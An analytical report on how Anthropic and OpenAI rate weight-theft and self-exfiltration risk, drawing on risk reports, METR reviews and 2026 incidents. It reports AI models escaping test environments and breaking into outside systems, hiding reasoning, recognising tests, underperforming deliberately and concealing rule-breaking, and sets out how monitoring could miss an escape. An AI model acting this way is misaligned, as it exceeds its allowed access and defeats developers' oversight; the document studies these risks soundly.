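This may be the April breach that *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes. Both incidents involved contractors and the same model, and both happened in April, but it isn't clear from the published details whether they were the same event.

The biological classifiers were off for this access, so the contractors had one of the advantages that a thief with the weights would have. But Anthropic could still end the contractors' access, which it could not do with a stolen copy.

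The incident is weak evidence about how hard the weights are to steal, because the contractors never got near the systems that hold them and so never tested the ten controls. It is stronger evidence about detection. Anthropic responded quickly once it knew of the problem, but it learned of it from an outsider after several weeks. If its monitoring of the weights had a similar gap, a slow theft could finish before anyone noticed.

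### The Roadmap and later versions of the policy

In the February report, Anthropic refers readers to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* for its plans to improve security. The roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that these are "public goals" and not commitments. Anthropic can change them, though it says it will try not to make them less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them.

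Completing a goal doesn't necessarily make the weights safer. Anthropic counted its goal of launching "moonshot R&D" projects as complete on 2 April 2026, when it had chosen two projects and started work on them. A rating for theft could improve only once the research had produced working protections. Another goal was "world-class internal red-teaming", in which the company would attack its own safeguards to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Previous goals* gives a target date of 1 January 2027 and records the goal as complete on 6 October 2026. That goal concerned safeguards against misuse, so its early completion isn't evidence about theft.

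Anthropic has revised the policy itself several times since February. It issued versions 3.1 and 3.2 in April, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, five weeks before the second Risk Report. In its later documentation for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic keeps the biological safeguards of Fable 5 and repeats the higher rating for misalignment.

The labels can also change between reports. The February report rated the risk from automated research "very low", but the security commentary describes the August rating as remaining at "low". Anthropic may have revised the rating in between. METR (2026), which reviewed the February section on automated research, wrote in May that it expected Anthropic to update the public text.

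### What the redactions hide

In a risk report from April 2026, Anthropic said it redacts details that would increase the risk of misuse, or that are commercially sensitive and of too little benefit to the public. Both of these general reasons are reasonable when applied to weight security. An attacker would want to know which controls have exceptions, and other readers don't need the controls' exact settings.

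Even so, some redactions in the February report make the theft rating hard to assess. Anthropic withheld all of variant 7, including its name and likelihood. The variant could be another way to steal the weights, or it could be unrelated to theft. Anthropic also withheld a section on its protections, the entire appendix just before the one on weight security, and part of the footnote on shutting down stolen copies. Readers can't tell whether the missing text would make the rating more or less convincing.

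In February, only one of the ten controls, two-person approval, carried a redacted note. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten, but does not identify which six. The company may have found more weaknesses, or it may have described the same ones more fully in the unredacted text. Only the first would be a reason to raise the rating, and outside readers cannot tell which happened. Anthropic could clarify this without helping a thief by stating whether the six caveats were new and whether they had changed its judgement about theft.

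The Roadmap also has redactions. All full-time employees can read the full version, as can the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. This lets some of the people who know the systems best object if the public version is misleading, but it also shows the full plans to the insiders whom ASL-3 doesn't claim to stop.

Outside reviewers can see some of the hidden text, but they haven't necessarily examined the part about theft. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that METR saw five passages missing from the public version of the section it reviewed, which was not the one on biological weapons. Since April, the Trust has had the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report, but thezvi notes that it didn't request one for the August report.

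Some gaps in the February report aren't due to redaction. It doesn't give a time period for its theft ratings or estimate how many theft attempts Anthropic expects. The company could give both without revealing anything about its defences, and readers could then tell whether a later report had changed the rating or only the wording.

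## How developers rate the risk that a model copies itself out

When Anthropic rates the risk of theft, it assumes that a thief first has to get close to the weights, but a model that copies out its own weights is already close to them. Anthropic's staff use Claude inside the company to write code and generate data, and some of the company's agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) have much the same access as the employees using them. RAND's attacker classes sort people by budget, team size and time, so they are little help in rating this risk.

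A rating for self-exfiltration depends on whether the model would try, whether it could succeed, whether anyone would catch it in time, and how much harm the copy would do. All four can change when a developer trains a new model, even if the defences stay the same.

Anthropic treats self-exfiltration as one of several "pathways" through which a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, could make a later catastrophe more likely. Other pathways include sabotaging safety research and hiding flaws in code. The company gives all the pathways a single overall rating, but for each one it lists reasons for reassurance and grades them weak, moderate or strong.

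In the self-exfiltration pathway, the model copies its weights to an outside server, sets up the software to run them, and buys or steals more computing power. It could then act without monitoring or safeguards. In its reports on later models, Anthropic adds a second danger, that people could steal the copy from a server less secure than the company's own. This could happen even if the model failed to keep itself running.

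### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic's first rating came in October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed Claude Opus 4 as practice for reports that the company's policy might later require. In the full report, Anthropic (2025) rates the risk across nine pathways as "very low but not negligible". It bases this on three claims about Opus 4:

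- It is unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during complex tasks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next, though it may still misbehave in rare situations.

The second claim draws partly on a test called SHADE-Arena, in which a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 wrote out its reasoning before acting, it always mentioned the side task, which made it easy to catch. Anthropic warned that the model might have performed better with better prompting.

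Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4 would try to escape. Automated testing produced attempts only in unusual conversations that led the model, over many turns, to believe that escape was the ethical choice. Opus 4 never tried to escape on its own initiative, even in staged situations where an escape looked likely to work. But Anthropic was not certain that the model would behave the same way if it learned that the company was about to retire it.

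Opus 4 behaved quite differently in tests where it was already running on an outside server. It was very likely to keep pursuing whatever goals its new instructions set, and unlikely to delete itself or report the escape. Good behaviour before an escape is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave afterwards. Anthropic still expected an escape to do limited damage, because it thought Opus 4 was very unlikely to pursue catastrophic goals of its own and too unreliable to support itself for long.

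Anthropic was reassured most by the chance of catching an attempt. It thought Opus 4 would have to plan an escape openly in its written reasoning and would fail visibly much more often than it succeeded. It also thought an agent with an ordinary technical employee's permissions was unlikely to get the weights out, though Anthropic had not tested this directly.

The rating covered Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 but not the newer Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Both newer models had shown signs of recognising when they were being tested, and Anthropic took this as a warning that future models might undermine its assessments.

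### Weaker reasons under the same label

Anthropic published its next two assessments in the first months of 2026. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview in April. The grades for self-exfiltration show how much the supporting case changed:

| Reason for reassurance | Opus 4 (2025) | Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
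|---|---|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to try | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Monitoring would probably catch it | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Security measures protect the weights | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| The model would struggle to survive outside | Moderate | Weak | Not listed |
| A successful escape would do limited harm | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| **Overall rating, all pathways** | Very low but not negligible | Very low but not negligible | Very low, but higher than for previous models |

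Three of the five reasons weakened, but the overall rating kept the words "very low." The first sign of change in the label is the comparison added in April.

Part of the drop in the grade for monitoring between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 may come from how Anthropic sorted the evidence. In the pilot, the monitoring entry also counted the chance that an outside computing provider would become suspicious. The wording about the model itself hardly changed, and Anthropic still expected Opus 4.6 to fail visibly much more often than it succeeded. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote only that the model "would not necessarily succeed on its first attempt". It had also found Mythos Preview better than earlier models at hiding its reasoning.

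The change matters because much of Anthropic's monitoring reviews a model's actions after the fact. This works well against a clumsy model, because the company can catch an early failure before a later attempt succeeds. Suppose, with invented figures, that each attempt has a 10% chance of success and that monitoring catches 80% of failures, preventing further attempts. A model that keeps trying until it gets out or is caught has about a 12% chance of getting out. If a more capable model succeeds on half its attempts, its overall chance rises to about 56% with the same monitoring.

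The grade for weight security fell to "weak" in February, the same month Anthropic relied on its security controls to argue that theft by people was unlikely. Both judgements can be right because several of the controls guard against stolen credentials, which a model working in an employee's normal session doesn't need.

Anthropic's case that an escape would do limited harm is less convincing. The company argues that an escape has less potential for major harm than most of the other pathways, and that catching a model trying to escape might reduce risk more than a successful escape would increase it. But once a copy is on an outside server, other people may be able to take it. In its theft ratings, Anthropic relies on the weights being hard to steal and does not claim that a stolen copy would be harmless. A more capable model should also be able to do more harm after escaping, yet the grade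 for limited harm stayed at moderate for all three models.

### A likelier motive

Anthropic made four supporting claims about Opus 4.6. It said that the model's training was relatively unlikely to produce consistent dangerous goals, that the company's tests had found none, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests. It also said that the model's limited capacity for hidden reasoning and long plans made ambitious harm very difficult under the company's safeguards.

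In the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic organised the case differently. It assessed whether the model would attempt something harmful separately from whether the attempt would succeed, because harm requires both. It had moderate confidence that Mythos Preview would not attempt any of the pathways, which was less confidence than it had in earlier models.

Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned released model but considered it riskier than any earlier model, because staff let it work more autonomously and it was better at getting around restrictions. It sometimes ignored instructions when it hit a technical obstacle, and very rarely tried to make this harder to notice or was dishonest about it. Anthropic put the rate of such concealment at less than 0.0002% of the model's outputs. A hypothetical hundred million outputs could still include nearly 200 cases.

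Because of this behaviour, Anthropic now thought the most likely cause of an escape was an extreme shortcut during a long task, such as running a copy elsewhere to help finish the work. A model could therefore copy itself out without escape being its goal. Anthropic thought such an extreme violation was unlikely and expected that the model would not try to hide it. That would make an attempt easier to catch, but one that worked the first time would still put the weights outside the company.

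The ratings are not strictly comparable because the scope of the reports changed as well as the models. The Opus 4.6 report covered eight pathways and included innocent mistakes in high-stakes work. The Mythos Preview report covered six, all inside Anthropic, and excluded "honest mistakes". It also rated the risk of "significantly harmful" outcomes, while the earlier reports rated the risk of catastrophic ones. Anthropic's February Risk Report also included the self-exfiltration pathway.

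### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report

METR read an unredacted copy of the Opus 4.6 report and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR agrees that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible" and that self-exfiltration contributed little to it. METR found no significant problem with the reasoning or information on that pathway.

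METR was much less satisfied with the general claims. It was "uncertain" whether Opus 4.6 was incapable of hiding misaligned goals. This weakens Anthropic's other evidence, since a test that finds no such goals is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden them. METR thought Opus 4.6 might recognise tests and behave better in them, and that Anthropic had not analysed this deeply enough. It also pointed to misbehaviour, such as cheating on tasks, that had persisted despite training.

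METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 couldn't do. The company relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees, which METR doubted would reliably catch new dangerous skills. METR wanted more predictions about which long tasks the model could complete, stated so that they could be proven wrong. It also wanted tests in which the model was trained to conceal its reasoning, since a model may have skills that ordinary prompting doesn't bring out.

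Anthropic's private answers settled some of METR's doubts and raised new ones. METR had worried about how the company checked whether its training tasks rewarded power-seeking, but downgraded this to a minor issue after seeing more results. An automated check had failed on 4% of the tasks, but staff had reviewed those by hand. Anthropic also said that the SHADE-Arena results for Opus 4.6 had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's skill at hiding side tasks. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

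METR also objected that Anthropic had focused on reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for successful behaviour, when misalignment could come from other stages. The Mythos Preview report partly answers this objection by discussing misbehaviour that a model learns in initial training and that later training fails to remove, but it doesn't resolve the uncertainty about hidden goals.

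METR agreed with the rating, but would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

### How the August report breaks the risk down

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is behaviour the company has already seen, such as getting around restrictions to finish a task. Unknown pervasive misalignment would be a severe, undetected problem affecting the model's behaviour in most situations. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in particular circumstances.

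For each kind, the company multiplies the probability of misaligned action by the harm expected from it and by the share of that harm its safeguards would fail to prevent. It then adds the three results:

**Risk = sum over the three kinds of (probability × expected harm × unmitigated share)**

Anthropic argues for each factor in words. The numbers below are invented, with harm measured on a scale where 100 is a catastrophe:

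| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement | Probability | Harm | Unmitigated share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low, and mitigation likely | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely, and mitigation only somewhat likely | 0.005 | 80 | 0.4 | 0.160 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Expected harm is low, and mitigation likely | 0.05 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.100 |

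The total is about 0.28, and more than half comes from pervasive misalignment, although it has only a 0.5% chance of occurring in this example. The known misbehaviour is almost certain to occur but contributes only about 6%. If better safeguards halved the unmitigated shares of the two kinds other than pervasive misalignment, the total would fall by only about a fifth.

The result therefore depends most on a probability that nobody can observe directly. If the chance of pervasive misalignment were 2% instead of 0.5%, the total would rise to about 0.76. Anthropic supports its estimate of "very unlikely" with its experience of earlier models, its knowledge of how it trains its models, and its test results. All three would be weaker evidence if a model could hide what it was doing.

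For this reason, the report's first claim, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, is more important than the formula suggests. It has no factor of its own, but the estimates of several factors rely on it. A model with strong covert abilities could lead Anthropic to underestimate both the probability of pervasive misalignment and the share of harm that gets past its safeguards. In the example, if the true probability were four times the estimate and the true share were twice the estimate, that kind of misalignment would contribute eight times as much risk.

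Anthropic assesses self-exfiltration as part of a claim about irreversible threats from using its models inside the company. It judges that it is likely to prevent catastrophic harm from these threats if the cause is known or context-dependent misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is pervasive. An escape is harder to contain than most sabotage because staff can repair damaged code or repeat a corrupted experiment, but they can't be sure of recovering every copy of the weights.

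The three results cover only unintentional misalignment that causes harm through one of eight listed pathways. Anthropic argues separately that its list is sufficient and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Splitting the risk into factors makes it easier to see where a judgement might be wrong, but it can't show whether the list is missing a pathway.

### Why "very low" became "low"

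SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the August rise in its misalignment rating to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Anthropic had disclosed three of these incidents on 30 July, about two weeks before it published the report.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes those three incidents and a fourth that the company found in August. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems during a cybersecurity test built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic's released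 versions have.

The incidents are ambiguous evidence about the models' goals. A model that attacks what it believes is a simulated target may only be doing what the test asks. It would be more worrying if the model noticed signs that the target was real and continued anyway. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked the letter back.

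Breaking into another organisation's systems differs from copying weights out of Anthropic, but the incidents resemble the kind of escape the company considered most likely in April, in which a model crosses a boundary while working on its task. They also show that a model can reach real systems when its developer believes it is confined. This is a reason to raise the harm expected from known misalignment in the August formula. In the worked example, multiplying that harm by ten would increase the total from about 0.28 to 0.44.

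In its search for the incidents, Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that had internet access. It found the fourth incident in that set while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It scanned these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is fairly reassuring about the number of incidents, but less so about how quickly the company would notice another.

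The fourth incident was a break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic took about seven months to find it, so nobody knew about it when Anthropic rated that model's risk "very low but not negligible" in February, or when METR cited the lack of major incidents as reassuring. METR's statement may still have been accurate, because it referred to the released model in public use. But some of the rise from "very low" to "low" may reflect better knowledge of a danger that already existed in February.

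Uncertainty about the models' behaviour was also growing. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledges models may be better than its researchers believe at recognising tests and understanding how it monitors them. A model might also deliberately do badly in a test of dangerous abilities. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, Anthropic became less confident that severe misalignment would be easy to notice.

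thezvi's commentary on the August report highlights two problems that add to this uncertainty. One is that Anthropic's training exposed models' written reasoning to grading "quite a lot". If training penalises a model for incriminating thoughts, it may learn to leave them out of the text that monitors read while still acting on them. Anthropic had acknowledged a version of this problem in the 2025 pilot, where it said that it had moved away from such pressure in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The other problem was a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Both weaken the claim that an attempted escape would give itself away.

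METR also reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. According to thezvi, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk is low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could therefore assess the company's reasoning, but had less opportunity to question the evidence behind it than in the Opus 4.6 review. In September, when Anthropic published its account of four incidents, it had still not assessed the transcripts of a fifth, in which the UK's AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned behaviour by Claude Mythos 5.

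## How OpenAI ties security to capability thresholds

OpenAI rates what each model can do, and that rating determines how well the company has to protect the model's weights. The rules are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy that dates from December 2023. OpenAI does not publish a rating for the risk of weight theft.

The framework tracks three fields in which a model could contribute to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each field has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at High could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a model at Critical could open unprecedented new ones.

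| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Helps people with basic technical training make known weapons | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole engineering of a biological threat without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of significant software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
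| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable engineering assistant | Fully automates AI research |

Once a model reaches High in any field, OpenAI must apply security controls while developing it. For the first two fields, OpenAI also needs safeguards against misuse before releasing the model to outside users. For self-improvement, the security controls are the only specific requirement.

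OpenAI sets the same security standard for High in all three fields, whereas Google DeepMind recommends different RAND levels for different abilities. So if a model is already rated High for biology, its weights get no extra protection when it also reaches High for cybersecurity, even though a thief would then gain both abilities.

At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a "Critical standard". It had not done so when it published version 2 of the framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical abilities.

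The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from 2023, made the link to theft more explicit. In it, OpenAI promised security suited to any model with a high or critical "pre-mitigation" risk, in order "to prevent model exfiltration". Pre-mitigation risk is the risk before counting safeguards such as refusals. This is the right measure for theft because a thief can remove those safeguards.

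Version 2 keeps much of this logic, since OpenAI tests a form of the model that rarely refuses requests. But OpenAI fits the tests to the access it expects people to have, and gives a planned release of the weights as an example of when to fine-tune the model before testing. A thief could also fine-tune a stolen model, so one that falls just short of High in OpenAI's tests might reach it after being stolen. OpenAI allows for some of this by treating any single test result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

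### What OpenAI discloses about its defences

An appendix to the framework lists the security practices for High models, including layered defences, access limited to what each job needs, round-the-clock monitoring, simulated attacks and independent audits. OpenAI says these practices should protect against external and internal adversaries, but doesn't say how capable those adversaries might be. It gives no RAND level and, unlike Anthropic, doesn't list the thieves its standard isn't meant to stop, so outsiders can't tell whether the standard is supposed to stop an engineer with access to the weights.

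OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules, has more detail. OpenAI encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, logs access to them and requires more than one person's approval. It also screens staff, limits how fast they can use the interfaces to the weights, and runs models in closed environments that restrict outgoing connections by default. Outside assessors check the controls. Many of these measures resemble the ten that Anthropic lists. An earlier OpenAI post covered the computers on which it trains its models, but McKay's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* describes those details as high-level.

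OpenAI gives no likelihood of theft in any of these documents, in words or numbers. It says in the governance framework that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, but it doesn't publish the estimates. If those estimates include theft as a route to harm, OpenAI has a private figure for the likelihood of theft, or at least an assumption about it.

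It is also unclear how OpenAI would know that its security had fallen short. The Preparedness Framework suggests measures of success for safeguards against misuse, such as the time it takes to fix a known jailbreak. The appendix has no comparable measures for security controls, though it calls for regular tests and audits and says OpenAI will publish summaries of the findings.

Most of the people who judge whether the protection is sufficient work for OpenAI. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards and residual risk. The group then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and can act without the group's advice. The main check on the leadership is the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can demand information. The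 board can also reverse a decision.

These judges may also consider what rivals do. If another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. This rule is stricter than Google DeepMind's, which can allow a developer to simply match others' security.

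### February to July 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High for cybersecurity for the first time. It applied the rating to GPT-5.3-Codex, which specialises in writing software, as a precaution. OpenAI explains in the governance framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence.

A High rating for cybersecurity requires the security controls, safeguards against misuse and, before large-scale internal use, safeguards against a misaligned model. Only the security controls directly address theft, and OpenAI had already announced additional ones in June 2025, when its models were approaching High for biology. The February rating may therefore have changed little about how the weights were protected. OpenAI based the rating on the model's abilities, not on anything it had learned about thieves.

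According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*, the July breach began when several of OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown bug to escape a test environment while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity exam. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's immediate response was to stop running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could resume.

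The breach concerned how agents behaved and how well OpenAI confined them. It is still somewhat relevant to weight security, because a gap that lets an agent reach the internet might also let someone send data out. But it provides little evidence of how many people want to steal OpenAI's weights or how close they have come to succeeding.

### The August requirements

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases this on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face breach, so the company had two separate reasons to tighten security within a few weeks.

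The new requirements included isolated test environments, restricted network access, more monitoring and "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. The weight protections were the only change announced in August and early September in which OpenAI specifically mentioned weights. It did not say what the enhancement was or which thieves it should stop.

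Better protection makes sense for such a model even without new information about thieves. A stolen copy could do more harm than a stolen copy of an earlier model, and Astra could also help someone break into OpenAI, whose infrastructure the Preparedness Framework names as a possible target.

Eleven days later, OpenAI described the wider changes. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It required stronger isolation for any work that runs model-written code. It had also reduced standing permissions and designed its networks so that one compromised program could not open a route to the internet.

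OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. For Astra, it monitored every use with tools. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

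In the August post, OpenAI describes security measures as limits on what AI systems "can access or affect". This definition is aimed at models, but some of the measures would also hinder thieves. For example, an intruder who takes over an engineer's account gains less if the account has few standing permissions. The monitoring is less likely to catch that intruder, because it inspects a model's internal activity, reasoning and actions, and a person can copy the model's weights without running it.

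### Astra reaches Critical

On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model. *Path to Astra* (2026) cites automated tests and expert-led trials in which the model broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of an operating system. OpenAI said that the rating requires stronger safeguards during development and before release, and that Astra's safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

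To reach that conclusion, the company considered two ways Astra could cause severe harm. Malicious people could use it, or the model could take unauthorised actions itself. OpenAI doesn't list weight theft separately. A thief would ordinarily count as a malicious user, but the safeguards OpenAI describes for such users are refusals, filters and restrictions on suspicious accounts. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals would not stop a thief, so OpenAI's conclusion assumes that the weights are secure, but the post offers no evidence that they are.

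OpenAI also planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. Restricting access this way, like the closer customer checks Anthropic described, makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

The designation raises the question of whether OpenAI followed its own framework, which calls for a halt at Critical until the company has specified the necessary standards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Yet it continued some work on Astra throughout August, and on 28 August it restarted the large training run for a future version of the model. OpenAI says it put new safety and security requirements in place before restarting the run.

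If those requirements are the missing Critical standard, OpenAI may have followed its policy. If they are something less, the framework required a broader halt than the one OpenAI carried out. The public posts don't settle which is true. OpenAI did not publish the requirements as a standard, and the public descriptions don't specify what level of protection the weights should have.

### The promised rewrite

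The press reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) went further and reported that OpenAI had admitted its rulebook was outdated. OpenAI itself was vaguer, saying it would "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment.

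OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It mentions a framework to codify this, which the company was still preparing in late September. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case for weight security would improve considerably on a list of controls, because developers would have to explain why the controls are enough. However, the guidelines' main headings are technical safeguards, operations and investigations of misalignment.

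An incident on 20 September followed the same pattern as July's. A model in training used a network misconfiguration to get limited internet access, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It also built a control system that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order.

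OpenAI seems not to have published a new edition of the Preparedness Framework by the end of November. The closest document is its 18 November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which sets out three stages for a model, namely research, internal use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access, and it has its strongest models try to escape from its research systems.

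Cutting research clusters off from the internet should also make it harder to steal weights from them. But the servers that handle customer requests still need a connection, and by RAND's reasoning a thief will target whichever copy of the weights is easiest to reach.

The November statement also says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, whereas the 2025 framework has the group review every deployment within its scope. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that four independent assessors signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November. Their first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, so they may reveal little about theft.

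OpenAI has since proposed thresholds for the whole industry. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, say they want developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each successive level of ability. They suggest measuring ability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, which again concerns the model's conduct. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, notes that the proposal leaves enforcement open.

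### Do thresholds avoid the guess or hide it?

A developer that sets its security by capability doesn't have to know how likely theft is, which is an advantage because the evidence on theft is poor. The developer can test a model's abilities before release, and if it acts whenever it can't rule out that the model has reached a threshold, it doesn't have to wait until it is certain. OpenAI announced stronger protection for Astra's weights the day after its experts reached their conclusion, without first having to prove that a particular state was trying to steal them.

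If a model is dangerous enough, the exact likelihood of theft may not matter much. Suppose, with invented figures, that a theft would do $10 billion of damage and that better security controls cost $50 million. The controls are worth buying if they reduce the chance of theft by more than half a percentage point. A company that thinks the chance is between 5% and 20%, and that the controls would halve it, should buy them wherever in that range the true chance lies.

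The capability threshold determines when OpenAI starts protecting the weights, but not how much protection is enough. That decision again depends on the likelihood of theft. If earlier spending has cut the chance to 0.8%, halving it again removes only 0.4 percentage points, and the same $50 million is no longer worth spending. It would still be worth spending if the chance were really 3%. OpenAI makes this kind of judgement whenever it declares that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

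A rating by threshold can also stay the same while the risk grows. Suppose a model has just reached High, its theft would do 50 units of harm, and the chance of theft is 2% a year. A year later, its successor is close to Critical, its theft would do 90 units of harm, and better-equipped thieves have raised the chance to 8%. The expected annual harm has risen from 1 unit to 7.2, but both models are rated High and require the same standard of security. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another LessWrong post, describes version 2's removal of the Low and Medium levels as a loss for a similar reason, since they had helped readers compare models on a finer scale.

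OpenAI could answer most of this objection without inventing a probability. It could keep its thresholds and state which attackers its controls should stop at High and at Critical, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind do in their different ways. Its governance framework already requires it to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might undermine that judgement. If it published the conditions that concern theft, outsiders would know which developments should make the company reconsider.

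## What evidence should change a rating

To rate the risk of weight theft, a developer has to estimate how capable the likely thieves are, how much they want the weights, how well the protections work, how much harm a stolen copy would do, and how likely anyone is to notice a theft. New evidence usually affects only one or two of these estimates. For example, a test showing that a model can help design a pathogen raises the estimated harm from a theft but is not evidence about the thieves. If a developer names the estimate it has changed, readers can check whether the evidence supports the new rating.

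A developer that notices a theft in progress may be able to stop it. The chance of noticing a theft also determines how much anyone can learn from the absence of known thefts, which is the most obvious argument for a low rating.

### "No theft is known, so the risk is low"

According to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is reassuring only to the extent that thefts would have become public.

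Let p be the chance that someone stole a developer's weights in some period, as judged before looking at the record. Let d be the chance that such a theft would be known by now. There are three possibilities: no theft happened (1 − p), a theft happened and is known (pd), or a theft happened and is still hidden, p(1 − d). If no theft is known, the second possibility drops out and the other two add up to 1 − pd. The chance that a hidden theft has happened is therefore:

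**p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)**

For a prior chance of 10%, the formula gives these results:

| Chance that a theft would be known (d) | Chance of a hidden theft, given that none is known |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

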